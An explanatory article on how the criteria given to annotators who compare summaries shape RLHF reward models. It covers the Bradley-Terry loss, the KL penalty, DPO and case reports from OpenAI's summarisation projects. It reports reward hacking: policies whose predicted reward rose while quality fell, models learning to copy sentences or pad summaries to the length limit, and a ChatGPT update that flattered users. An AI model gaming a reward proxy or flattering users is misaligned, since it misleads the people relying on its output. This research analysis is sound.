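# How the criteria for comparing summaries shape what a reward model learns

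## How a choice between two summaries becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its writing. Annotators compare two texts at a time and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, and then train the language model to write texts that the reward model scores highly. Summarisation was one of the early uses of RLHF on language. RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes its role in that process as mostly shaping style, along with preferences that are hard to quantify.

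What makes a summary good is a preference of that kind. Take a notice from a town council:

> The Mill Street library will close on 3 March for roof repairs. The council expects the work to take about six weeks. During the closure borrowers can return books to the Park Road branch, and the council will not charge late fees.

And two summaries of it:

> A: The Mill Street library closes on 3 March and reopens six weeks later. Return books to Park Road; there are no late fees.

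> B: The Mill Street library closes on 3 March for roof repairs, which the council expects to take about six weeks.

Summary A has better coverage, because it tells someone with a library book at home where to take it and that there will be no fine. But A also turns an estimate into a fixed date, so someone hoping to book a room at Mill Street in mid-April is better off with B, which contains nothing that the notice doesn't support. A is the better choice if the question is which summary helps borrowers more, and B is if the question is which one is accurate. If the question is just "which is better?", the answer depends on how much weight the person answering gives to helping borrowers and to accuracy.

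People can disagree about whether a fuller summary with an error is better than an accurate one that leaves more out. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a bride-to-be worried that she would cry while trying on wedding dresses in front of her future mother-in-law, and that her bridal party was hard to organise. One summary mentioned both worries but wrongly said she was unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other was accurate but left out most of the post. Four annotators chose the first summary and three chose the second. The researchers picked this case from ten disputed ones because it illustrated the trade-off so clearly, so we can't infer from it how common such disagreements are.

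### From choices to a score

The procedure in that project is still the basic recipe. It starts from a language model already trained to imitate human-written summaries. Once further training begins, researchers call the model that writes the summaries the policy.

For each post, Stiennon and colleagues first drew summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the original imitation model and the post author's own summary, then sent pairs of them to annotators. Each annotator wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean before reading the post, then read it and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. Most pairs went to a single annotator. Where several people judged the same training pair, they agreed with each other 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even the researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed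 with each other only 73% of the time on one subset of the pairs.

The reward model starts as a copy of the imitation model, with an added layer that outputs a single number for a given post and summary. The training formula uses only which summary won, not the strength of the preference recorded on the nine-point scale. Lambert calls this the most common practice. Meta's Llama 2 models used the strength of each preference to set the margin by which the winner's score had to lead, but the team dropped the margin in Llama 3 after its benefit shrank at larger scale.

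To connect scores with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Writing r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two summaries of the same post:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), a curve that turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 points more than B, the predicted chance that an annotator picks A is sigmoid(2), or about 88%. It makes no difference whether the scores are 5 and 3 or 1 and −1. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

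loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

averaged over all the pairs. When the chosen summary already leads by 2, the loss on that pair is 0.13. When the annotator in fact picked the summary that trails by 2, it is 2.13, and the pair pulls much harder on the model's parameters.

The score gap for a disputed pair reflects how often annotators preferred one summary to the other, but not their reasons. If a model could fit the wedding-dress pair exactly, the loss would be lowest at a predicted preference of four in seven, which means a score gap of log(4/3), or about 0.29. The same gap would fit equally well if the two summaries were nearly identical and seven annotators had more or less guessed.

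The word "chosen" can also mislead. Lambert points out that the chosen text is only better than the alternative shown beside it, and both may be wrong. When both summaries are inaccurate, even an annotator who cares strongly about accuracy has to pick one, and that summary gets the higher score.

### From a score to a policy

In the last step the policy writes summaries of many posts, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more probable. The reward is not the bare score, though. Stiennon and colleagues used

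R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where x is the post, y the summary, π(y|x) the probability that the policy writes that summary, and π₀(y|x) the probability that the original imitation model would have written it. The second term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The number β sets its strength. In their main runs β was 0.05, so a summary that had become ten times as probable as it was under the original model lost 0.05 × log 10, or about 0.12 points of reward.

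The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output. It also keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, which matters because a reward model is reliable only near its training data. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) also make this point in *Direct Preference Optimization*. When the OpenAI team weakened the penalty far enough, predicted preference kept rising while annotators liked the summaries less. This is a case of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it was meant to represent falls. Most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026, according to Lambert.

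The penalty limits how far the policy moves, and the reward model sets the direction. The penalty can't distinguish between criteria. If training raises the probability of a summary with an invented date and of a summary without one by the same factor, both receive the same penalty.

Training a policy on this reward can also turn a slight preference among annotators, on any criterion, into a strong tendency in the policy's summaries. Rafailov and colleagues give the formula for the policy that would maximise this reward exactly, which writes each summary with probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). With the four-to-three gap of 0.29 and a β of 0.05, the odds of the first summary over the second go up by a factor of about 315. A real training run may fall far short of that optimum, but there is still no reason to expect a policy to reproduce the proportions in which annotators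 disagreed.

One of two common alternatives to this last step is best-of-n selection, in which developers leave the policy unchanged, draw n summaries of the same text, and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. Stiennon and colleagues describe this as a mildly optimised policy that needs no training. Its divergence from the original model is log n − (n−1)/n, or 3.2 for n = 64, compared with 14 for their larger policy trained with reinforcement learning.

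Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. They rearranged the formula for the optimal policy so that β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry loss. Developers can then train the policy directly on the annotators' choices. Lambert reports that developers of leading models still use DPO and its relatives extensively because these methods are simple, although several comparisons found that they perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning.

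### What the reward model has to go on

Each record in the reward model's training set contains a source text, two summaries, and a mark for the one the annotator chose, but not the instructions the annotator was given. The data would have the same format whether those instructions were a ten-page guide with a paragraph on accuracy or a single line asking for the better summary. A criterion therefore affects the reward model only by changing which summaries annotators choose. The same limit applies to DPO, which trains on the same records. If an AI judge (a language model standing in for the annotator) makes the choices, its prompt contains the criteria, but the reward model is still trained only on the choices.

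Suppose two groups of annotators judge the same 1,000 pairs of summaries, their instructions differ only by one sentence about accuracy, and that sentence changes 30 choices. Apart from chance, any difference between the reward models trained on their choices comes from those 30 pairs. If the sentence changes no choices, it has no effect on the reward.

The sampled summaries also limit what a reward model can learn. If no summary in any pair repeats itself, the annotators' choices contain no information about non-redundancy, even if every annotator cares about it. The model can also learn features that the written criteria don't mention, if the summaries differ in them. Annotators who pick summaries for their coverage will often pick the longer one, and a reward model can fit many of those choices by scoring length.

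It is usually hard to infer people's reasons from their choices. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied comparisons of answers to scientific questions. They write that the reason for a preference is generally not known, perhaps not even to the person who expressed it. They also observe that many annotation protocols deliberately underspecify the criteria and leave the reward model to learn them implicitly from the judgements.

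### Three places where a criterion can be lost

A criterion developers care about can fail to affect the reward because nobody wrote it down, annotators did not apply it, or the reward model did not learn it.

Leaving a criterion out of the instructions is sometimes deliberate. Hou and colleagues note that when annotators are experts in the subject, the people collecting the data often think it isn't their place to prescribe what the experts should consider. Annotators may also apply a criterion that the instructions omit. Many will reject a summary that contains a false statement without being told to, but each annotator, rather than the developers, then decides how much a false statement matters.

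A criterion can also appear in the instructions but have little effect on the choices. An annotator who doesn't check the reopening date against the council's notice will pick summary A in good faith. Annotators may also read the same word differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Asking annotators the same question again, the usual quality check, misses this. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give the same answers and look reliable while judging something the developers didn't ask about.

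It is less certain how far this worry applies to summaries. Ghafouri and colleagues draw mostly on survey research and on ratings of value-laden material. In their analysis of harm ratings, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They accept that comparisons are probably sound when there is a clear difference in quality, as there is in many pairs of summaries, though not in the library pair.

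An annotator who chooses against a criterion hasn't necessarily neglected it. OpenAI's instructions listed accuracy, but ranked it below capturing the essence of the post. The four annotators who preferred the inaccurate wedding-dress summary may have missed the error, or they may have noticed it and thought it less serious than the other summary's faults. Their preference labels would be the same either way, because the labels record only which summary each annotator chose.

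Finally, the reward model may fail to learn a criterion that the choices reflect. Stiennon and colleagues tested for this by having annotators make small edits that improved existing summaries. A separate set of people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, and the larger of the two main reward models scored it higher 82.8% of the time. When the improving edits also made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The model was more biased towards length than the annotators were. It did very well on at least one kind of accuracy, scoring the original summary higher in 97.2% of cases when the researchers swapped the roles of the people in it.

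If a reward model failed to learn something its labels already contained, a larger model or more comparisons might help, but clearer instructions to annotators won't. In the OpenAI experiments, doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out choices by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. This accuracy measures how well the model predicts what annotators chose, so if they never checked the reopening date, a better reward model will predict more reliably that they pick summary A.

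## What annotators have been told: the published instructions

Developers who collect comparisons of summaries usually tell annotators what makes a summary good, and several have published their instructions. The four criteria that recur, under various names, are helpfulness, relevance, readability and non-redundancy. They overlap, but a summary can do badly on one and well on the other three. None of the four covers accuracy, so a summary can look good on all of them and still be wrong.

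### Four common criteria

Readability is whether the summary is clear and well formed when someone reads it by itself. This summary of the library notice is not:

> It closes on 3 March for an expected six weeks. They can take them to Park Road, and there will be no late fees.

Everything in the summary comes from the notice, but a reader who hasn't seen the notice can't tell what is closing, or who can take what to Park Road. Someone who has just read the notice will fill in the library, the borrowers and the books without noticing that the summary leaves them out. Stiennon and colleagues found that having annotators write down their interpretations of the summaries before reading the post brought out ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

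Non-redundancy is whether the summary avoids telling the reader the same thing twice:

> The Mill Street library will close on 3 March for an expected six weeks. Borrowers can return books to Park Road, with no late fees. The library will be shut from 3 March.

The last sentence adds nothing. That is a small annoyance in a long summary, but under a tight limit, such as the 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) that Stiennon and colleagues set, the sentence takes the place of other information.

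An annotator can judge readability and non-redundancy from the summary alone. Relevance, which is whether the summary selects what matters in the source and leaves out the rest, also requires the source. Suppose the council's notice had gone on to describe the roof:

> The Mill Street library, which has a Welsh slate roof from 1931, will close on 3 March for an expected six weeks. Borrowers can return books to Park Road, with no late fees.

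A borrower still learns everything useful. A better summary would drop the slate, and an annotator might guess that without reading the notice. But an annotator must read the notice to tell whether the summary has also left out something important.

Helpfulness is how well the summary serves its reader's purpose, so an annotator has to know or imagine who the reader is. Summary B from the earlier example gives the main news of the notice (the closure, the reason for it and its expected length) clearly and without repetition. Someone hoping to book a room at the library needs little more, but the same summary isn't much help to someone with a book due back on 10 March.

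Now suppose a summary has the wrong date:

> The Mill Street library will close on 10 March for an expected six weeks. Borrowers can return books to Park Road, with no late fees.

This summary is readable, doesn't repeat itself and selects the right things, but an annotator who knew that the library closes a week earlier than it says would presumably not call it helpful. So accuracy can still count under these four criteria, but only if the annotator checks the date, which the criteria give them no particular reason to do.

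### The evaluations behind the criteria

These criteria predate reward models and go back to the evaluations of summarisation systems that NIST, the US standards institute, ran at its Document Understanding Conferences (DUC) and later its Text Analysis Conferences (TAC). *The Challenging Task of Summary Evaluation* (Lloret, Plaza and Aker, 2017) reports that the tasks and procedures changed over the years, but that the organisers always measured readability, coverage of content and non-redundancy.

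People rated each summary's readability on a five-point scale, answering questions such as whether every pronoun referred to something. Most methods for judging content compared the summary with human-written reference summaries. Judges might break the references into small units of meaning and count how many the summary contained. From 2004 the organisers also used ROUGE, a program that counts the words and word sequences a summary shares with the references. Both methods measure coverage, so a false statement lowers neither count, although it takes up space that a true one could have used.

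Responsiveness was the criterion closest to helpfulness. *A Data Set for the Analysis of Text Quality Dimensions in Summarization Evaluation* (Mieskes, Loza Mencía and Kronsbein, 2020) explains that judges assessed how much information a summary gave on a specific topic statement. Because they had this statement, judges had less need to imagine what a reader might want.

Mieskes and colleagues adapted the 2007 DUC guidelines and asked 26 trained annotators to rate summaries of web documents on 11 qualities: non-redundancy, referential clarity, grammaticality, focus, structure, coherence, readability, information content, spelling, length and overall quality. Several of these are parts of what other researchers call readability. The library summary with the unexplained "it" would fail on referential clarity but might pass on readability, which here mostly meant word choice.

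Information content replaced responsiveness because the document collections were too broad and varied for a specific topic statement. Annotators rated how much they had learned from the summary, assuming they had known little about the topic before.

The 11 qualities don't include accuracy, and people can feel they have learned a lot from a false sentence. A likely reason for the omission is that summarisation systems had long worked mainly by copying sentences from their sources, as did most of the systems in this study. A copied sentence can mislead out of context, but it seldom adds anything that the source doesn't contain.

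Accuracy has a heading of its own in SummEval, a set of human ratings that researchers at Yale and Salesforce released in 2020, when many systems were composing their own sentences. SummEval has four criteria:

- Coherence is how well the sentences fit together into an organised whole.
- Consistency is whether the source supports every statement in the summary. Annotators had instructions to penalise invented facts.
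- Fluency is the quality of the individual sentences.
- Relevance is the selection of important content. Annotators were to penalise both redundancy and excess information.

SummEval splits readability into two criteria and includes non-redundancy in relevance. It has no equivalent of helpfulness, since its annotators had no particular reader to consider. The same name can also mean different things in different projects. In SummEval, coherence means how well the parts of a summary fit together, whereas Stiennon and colleagues used the word for a summary that is easy to understand by itself and free of English errors.

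### What training projects asked for

One early reward model for summaries was trained on ratings collected for another study. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) paid crowd workers to rate summaries of news articles for *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, which studied how far automatic metrics could cut the cost of human evaluation. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) used those ratings to train the reward model in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*.

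OpenAI collected its own comparisons for three summarisation projects: one on news and Reddit posts in 2019, Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit project in 2020, and one on novels in 2021. Its 2022 InstructGPT models learned to follow many kinds of instruction, including requests for summaries. *SCURank* (Wang, Lin and Kao, 2026) trained small summarisation models on summaries ranked by a formula rather than by annotators.

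| Project | Criteria for the training data | Criteria for evaluating the result |
|---|---|---|
| Böhm and colleagues, 2019 | Overall quality, from workers who also rated fluency and redundancy | Informativeness and conciseness; for rephrased summaries, also grammaticality and faithfulness |
| OpenAI, news and Reddit, 2019 | Useful; accurate on the important points; makes sense on its own; adds nothing to the text | The same |
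| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style, with more weight towards the top of the list | Overall preference; ratings of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality |
| OpenAI, novels, 2021 | Coverage, accuracy and coherence; abstraction, mainly for higher-level summaries | Overall quality; also coverage, accuracy, coherence and abstraction |
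| OpenAI, InstructGPT, 2022 | Helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness | Truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Amount of information that other models' summaries also contain | Faithfulness, conciseness and completeness; overall preference |

The training criteria in the earliest project omit accuracy. Chaganty and colleagues took their guidelines from DUC, concentrated on the quality of the language and left the choice of content for later work. They describe showing each annotator a summary but do not mention showing the article. The reward model that Böhm and colleagues trained received both. But if the annotators never saw the article, their ratings could hardly favour a correct date over a wrong one, unless the error made the summary read oddly.

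OpenAI's 2019 instructions were a few lines long, and two of those lines concerned accuracy. A good summary stated the important points accurately, and a bad one included information that wasn't in the text. For news, a summary was also bad if it contained quotations that did not appear word for word in the article.

Accuracy was the third of six criteria in the 2020 instructions, and its definition was unusual. Annotators were to consider whether the summary contained the same information as the post, so a summary could fail by omitting information as well as by inventing it. InstructGPT's annotators had a narrower definition for summaries, under which a truthful summary doesn't add details that are not in the input.

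Accuracy also depends on what counts as the source. In the 2021 project, models summarised short passages of a novel, then summarised those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Annotators judged each summary against the text it directly summarised. In one case, a model summarised a request for a dance in *Pride and Prejudice* as a marriage proposal. If the summary of that summary had repeated the error, an annotator following the guidelines should have accepted it as accurate.

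The instructions were vaguer about helpfulness. In 2019 OpenAI told its annotators to look for a "useful" summary but didn't say who would use it. The nearest criterion in 2020 was purpose, meaning the purpose of the original post. A summary of a post asking for advice should therefore ask for advice too, which serves the person who wrote the post. Stiennon and colleagues did have in mind a reader who sees only the summary, but not one with any particular need. InstructGPT's annotators had more information about what would help, because they could read the user's request.

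Few of the training instructions mention repetition directly. Chaganty and colleagues had workers rate redundancy separately, but Böhm and colleagues used only the overall score. OpenAI's published 2019 instructions do not mention repetition, although the researchers wrote that they had told annotators to penalise it. A year later, the instructions included it under conciseness, fifth on the list.

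By 2021 OpenAI was also telling annotators to treat the length of each summary as a budget and choose the summary that made better use of it, so a 200-token summary wouldn't win simply by containing more than a 100-token one. In the same guidelines, coverage meant leaving out minor details as well as including important ones, which made it closer to what other projects call relevance.

None of the projects that collected a single choice gave numerical weights for the criteria. Stiennon and colleagues told annotators that criteria near the top of the list generally counted for more, but that there were no "hard and fast rules" for trading one against another. An annotator could follow those instructions carefully and choose either of the original library summaries. A is arguably better on essence, which comes first, and B is better on accuracy, which comes third, but the instructions don't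 specify how much better A must be on essence to make up for its false reopening date.

Researchers can also ask annotators about each quality separately. For each summary, Mieskes and colleagues asked their trained annotators how much each quality should count towards its overall quality. In a later experiment, they had crowd workers compare summaries in pairs and make a separate choice for each of six qualities, including readability, non-redundancy and information content. They collected 43,218 choices on 49 topics. This takes a lot of labour, but it records the judgements that a single choice combines.

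Annotators also learn from more than the published instructions. Stiennon and colleagues put new annotators through paid training in which, for some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the annotators who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, then answered questions in a shared chat room and held office hours. In the 2019 project, the data-labelling company Scale gave the written description to a small trusted group, collected cases on which that group agreed, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. In both projects, annotators could learn to weigh the criteria in ways that nobody had written down.

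This kind of training can also show that a criterion is impractical. Chaganty and colleagues gave their workers a ten-question tutorial, and at first also asked them about focus, coherence and referential clarity. They dropped these three criteria because workers couldn't reliably identify errors of these kinds in short summaries.

### When evaluators use different criteria

Developers often judge the finished model by criteria other than those used to label its training data. Stiennon and colleagues mainly measured how often annotators preferred a model's summaries to the reference summaries, but they also collected ratings from 1 to 7 on separate scales. On the accuracy scale, any statement that the post didn't support, however small, limited the score to 5, and a single substantial one meant a 4. On the coverage scale, a summary that lacked an important piece of information scored 4.

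On these scales, library summary A might get 4 for accuracy and 7 for coverage, and B might get 7 and 4. A training label for the same pair would record only whether the annotator chose A or B. Annotators were also to consider style and conciseness when they compared summaries for training, but the evaluation had no separate scale for either.

The researchers changed the instructions again to test the Reddit-trained models on news articles. They asked annotators to place less emphasis on how smoothly the sentences ran, so that they wouldn't penalise the reference summaries for having originally been bullet points. They also asked for less emphasis on matching the article's intent. A model that had learned from the Reddit comparisons to write flowing prose and reflect the author's purpose would get less credit for either on news.

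Böhm and colleagues had a wider gap between their training and evaluation criteria. Their reward model was trained on ratings of language quality, but five people later rated summaries of 30 articles for informativeness and conciseness. For a system that extracted sentences and then rephrased them, three people rated summaries of 20 articles and also considered grammaticality and faithfulness. If a system did well on faithfulness in that test, the training criteria couldn't be credited, because they didn't include faithfulness.

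The 2021 project on novels used the same names for the criteria but a different source. Annotators read the whole book before the final evaluation, so the mistaken marriage proposal would now count as an error.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when criteria conflicted in the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The developers explained that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about, but that putting them first in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for future work. An annotator who followed both sets of instructions could reasonably choose library summary A for the training data and B in the evaluation. The reward model would then learn to prefer A, even though the evaluators would be looking for B.

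Wang and colleagues used three sets of criteria within one project. To rank summaries of the same article by nine language models, they had one of the nine, GPT-4o-mini, split each summary into short statements, and then grouped the statements that had the same meaning. The score of a summary was

score = (sum of the group sizes of its statements) / √(length in tokens)

so a statement counts for more if it appears in more of the summaries. The article itself does not enter the calculation. Suppose a summary of 64 tokens contains three statements, from groups of 8, 5 and 2. Its score is 15/8, or 1.88. With an invented detail of eight tokens that no other summary contains, the score becomes 16/√72, or 1.89. If two other summaries contain the same invention, it becomes 18/√72, or 2.12. Agreement among nine models is some evidence that a statement is faithful to the article, but a mistake that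 several of them share counts as important information.

Wang and colleagues used AI judges to compare the models they trained on these rankings. The judges' prompt covered the richness and importance of the information but, like the formula, not its accuracy. The researchers also had people rate the summaries for faithfulness (accuracy), completeness (coverage) and conciseness (which includes non-redundancy), three criteria that have become common since 2024. Readability, which made up much of the list that Mieskes and colleagues adapted from DUC, is no longer included, presumably because current models seldom write summaries that people can't follow.

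## Case reports: what happened when systems were trained on these judgements

OpenAI has published accounts of three cases in which training on people's judgements had unintended effects. In 2019 its summarisation models learned to copy sentences, in 2020 they learned to write as much as the length limit allowed, and in 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it flatter its users. OpenAI didn't vary the criteria while holding everything else fixed in any of these cases, so the accounts can suggest that a criterion mattered but can't isolate its effect.

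### The 2019 models that learned to copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Annotators picked the best of four summaries of each text, and each main model learned from 60,000 of these choices. The researchers collected the choices during training so that annotators always judged summaries from recent versions of the policy, and they retrained the reward model 19 times. The main models never trained on human-written summaries.

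These models summarised mostly by copying. On Reddit, 71% of their sentences appeared word for word in the post, and on news, 98% appeared in the article. The researchers also trained GPT-2 to imitate human-written summaries, and gave one version both kinds of training. Each pair of figures in the table gives Reddit first, then news.

| Source of the summaries | Sentences copied whole | Accurate summaries, out of 30 | How often annotators preferred the main model |
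|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, trained on annotators' choices | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 | – |
| GPT-2 with no further training | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 | 96% / 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human-written summaries | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 | 97% / 80% |
| Imitation first, then annotators' choices | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 | 80% / 74% |
| Human-written summaries | 1% / 3% | not checked | 96% / 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 100% / 100% | not checked | 45% / 40% |

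The researchers judged accuracy themselves. To measure preferences, they used the same workforce and instructions as in training and took the majority vote of three annotators on each of 1,024 texts. They called this kind of evaluation "perilous" because it can show that a model has learned what annotators choose without showing that those choices reflect what the researchers cared about.

The main models copied the first three words of a Reddit post 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a greeting or a filler word such as "hi" or "so". Untrained GPT-2 also skipped these openings, so the models may not have learned to do so from the annotators.

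Nothing in the 2019 instructions counted against copying. A summary could consist of the first two sentences of the library notice: "The Mill Street library will close on 3 March for roof repairs. The council expects the work to take about six weeks." It would be accurate, make sense on its own and contain nothing that wasn't in the notice, but it would be no use to someone with a book to return. The instructions did ask for a "useful" summary that stated the important points, but an annotator could decide that the closure was the important point.

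### Accuracy, or a quick check for copying?

One of the two explanations Ziegler and colleagues offer is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Before this training, GPT-2 occasionally copied a sentence. Those sentences were true, so annotators chose them, and training made copying more common. If this explanation is right, the annotators followed their instructions, which had no criterion against copying.

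The other explanation is that annotators weren't really checking accuracy. Spotting a copied sentence takes much less time than verifying a paraphrase, and the annotators wanted to work quickly. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a blog post about the project, gives their likely rule of thumb as "if the summary copies, then select it."

Most of the comparisons can't distinguish between these explanations, because the models that copied more were also more accurate. Human-written summaries are a better test because they rarely copy, and the researchers considered them accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Annotators still preferred the first three sentences of the text to the human-written summary on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that what the annotators had evaluated did not match the quality they wanted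 the model to learn.

The news figure is weaker evidence for a shortcut than it looks. When Stiennon and colleagues later had annotators rate both articles' opening sentences and human-written summaries, the opening sentences again came out ahead. To see whether this was an error, the researchers examined the 20 of 143 cases in which annotators had rated the opening at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. Of those 20 human-written summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. News sites had written them as highlights for people who could already see the headline. The researchers decided that the annotators' judgements were reasonable. The 2019 project also cut articles to 500 tokens, so a summary written from a longer article could include true statements that its annotators had no way to confirm.

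A shortcut is more plausible on Reddit. The annotators in the 2020 project, who had longer instructions and closer supervision, gave poor ratings to summaries that just copied the start of a post. In one example, a post by someone who had forgotten to give her boss her schedule, the first two sentences got 7 out of 7 for accuracy but 3 for overall quality, and the author's own summary got 6.

The agreement rates also suggest that the 2019 annotators had their own way of judging. On a sample of Reddit posts with four summaries each, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, two annotators 46%, and a researcher and an annotator 38%. Two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. (The main text gives 46% as the rate between researchers and annotators, but the fuller table in the appendix lists it as the rate between annotators.) Annotators therefore seem to have agreed with each other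 more than with the researchers, as they would if many of them used the same shortcut, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure. In a separate task, picking the most cheerful continuation of a story, annotators agreed more often with researchers (44%) than with each other (38%).

The researchers say they asked annotators to penalise redundancy, but the printed instructions leave this out, so it isn't entirely clear what the annotators were told. They may have learned to do it from about 100 comparisons that the researchers had labelled as examples. The models trained on the annotators' judgements repeated themselves very little, but so did the model that only imitated human-written summaries, so the low repetition can't be credited to the annotators.

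Quality control was also weak. Scale, the data-labelling company, tested its freelancers only on summaries from the untrained model, so the test questions became recognisable as the policy changed. Because the researchers collected choices during training, some of a careless annotator's work could reach the reward model before anyone noticed. The researchers said this was why they failed to detect and penalise the check for copying.

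An accident in the story-continuation task showed how strongly a written criterion can affect the reward. The instructions told annotators to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. A bug then reversed the sign of the reward but left the model's writing fluent, and the model soon produced only sexually explicit text. The annotators must have applied the criterion, which is much quicker to check than accuracy, consistently enough for the reward model to learn it well.

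Ziegler and colleagues thought that asking for a single choice was part of the difficulty. When all four summaries have faults, annotators have to decide which fault matters most, and two honest annotators may disagree. The researchers suggested asking annotators to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it. Annotators who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that each of them has found a real one.

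### What changed in 2020

Many of the same researchers worked on the 2020 project, and they blamed the earlier results largely on the labels. According to OpenAI's blog post about that project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the 2019 annotators often gave high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average.

Annotators now had six described criteria and a worked example instead of a few lines of instructions. The researchers collected choices in large batches between rounds of training, which gave them time to check the work. They hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, which reduced the incentive to take shortcuts. They also discussed disagreements with individual annotators on video calls, and dismissed those who did the worst work.

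Researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on a subset of pairs, and annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time on the same subset, with overlapping margins of error. These rates aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, because annotators in 2020 chose between two summaries instead of four. But in 2019 a researcher was much more likely to agree with another researcher than with an annotator, and in 2020 that gap had disappeared. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that annotators and researchers agreed 73% of the time across the whole training set. The rate was about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs and 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

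The researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Some of their disagreements must therefore have arisen because one of them had missed something, or had weighed it differently until they talked. Most training labels were made without such discussion.

The 2020 models did not learn to simply copy the posts. Stiennon and colleagues measured copying by finding the longest sequence of word pairs that a summary shared with its post, in the same order but possibly with gaps. For the larger model, the share of the summary covered by this sequence fell from 48.9% in the imitation model it started from to 46.0% after training on annotators' choices. For the smaller model, it rose from 49.0% to 53.3%.

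The new instructions don't obviously explain the result. None of their six criteria penalises copying either, so an explicit penalty was evidently not necessary. Copied sentences would do well on one of the criteria, style, which is whether the summary is written in the same style as the post.

Better supervision may have been enough on its own to remove the shortcut. But the starting point had also changed. The 2020 policies had already learned to imitate human-written summaries, which seldom copy, and the KL penalty kept them fairly close to that behaviour. In 2019, the model that was first trained by imitation copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit, even though its reward came from the earlier, less closely supervised annotators. The 2020 models were also larger, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. The OpenAI team didn't train a model with the old instructions and the new starting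 point, or with the new instructions and the old starting point, so the published results can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the other changes.

### Better coverage, and longer summaries

The 2020 models trained on annotators' choices did well by their annotators' standards. Annotators preferred the smaller model's summaries to the ones written by the posts' authors 61% of the time, and the larger model's about 70% of the time. For a model ten times the smaller one's size that was trained only by imitation, the rate was 43%.

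The models trained on annotators' choices scored higher than the imitation models in separate ratings of accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality, with the largest gain in coverage. Models with higher coverage scores also tended to have higher overall scores. Annotators gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the summaries from the larger model trained on these choices, compared with 20% of those from the imitation model of the same size and 23% of those written by humans.

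That fits the instructions, which ranked the essence of the post first, but it doesn't show that this ranking caused the gain. All the models, including the imitation models, already wrote coherently, so coherence had little room to improve. The policies also raised coverage by writing longer summaries.

Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries. When they compared two summaries by the larger imitation model, they picked the longer one 56.9% of the time, and the larger reward model scored the longer one higher 60.3% of the time. Training on that reward amplified the preference, and the policies consistently wrote summaries close to the longest length allowed.

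To estimate how much of the models' success came from length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the annotators' choices. It used two things to predict each choice: which models had written the summaries, and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. In symbols,

P(summary 1 chosen) = sigmoid(q₁ − q₂ + b × log(L₁/L₂))

where q₁ and q₂ stand for the quality of the two models, L₁ and L₂ for the lengths of the summaries, and b for the effect of length. Setting the last term to zero gives the preference expected between summaries of equal length. For the larger model against the human-written summaries, it fell from about 70% to 65%. Length accounted for about a third of the larger model's advantage over the imitation model of the same size.

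Most of the gain therefore remained, but the correction is crude. Adding where to return books makes a summary of the library notice both longer and better, and the regression removes credit for useful additions like this along with credit for padding. Whether length is a fault depends on the criteria. The 2020 instructions asked for both a good representation of the post and a concise summary, and the researchers acknowledged that the right balance depends on what the summary is for.

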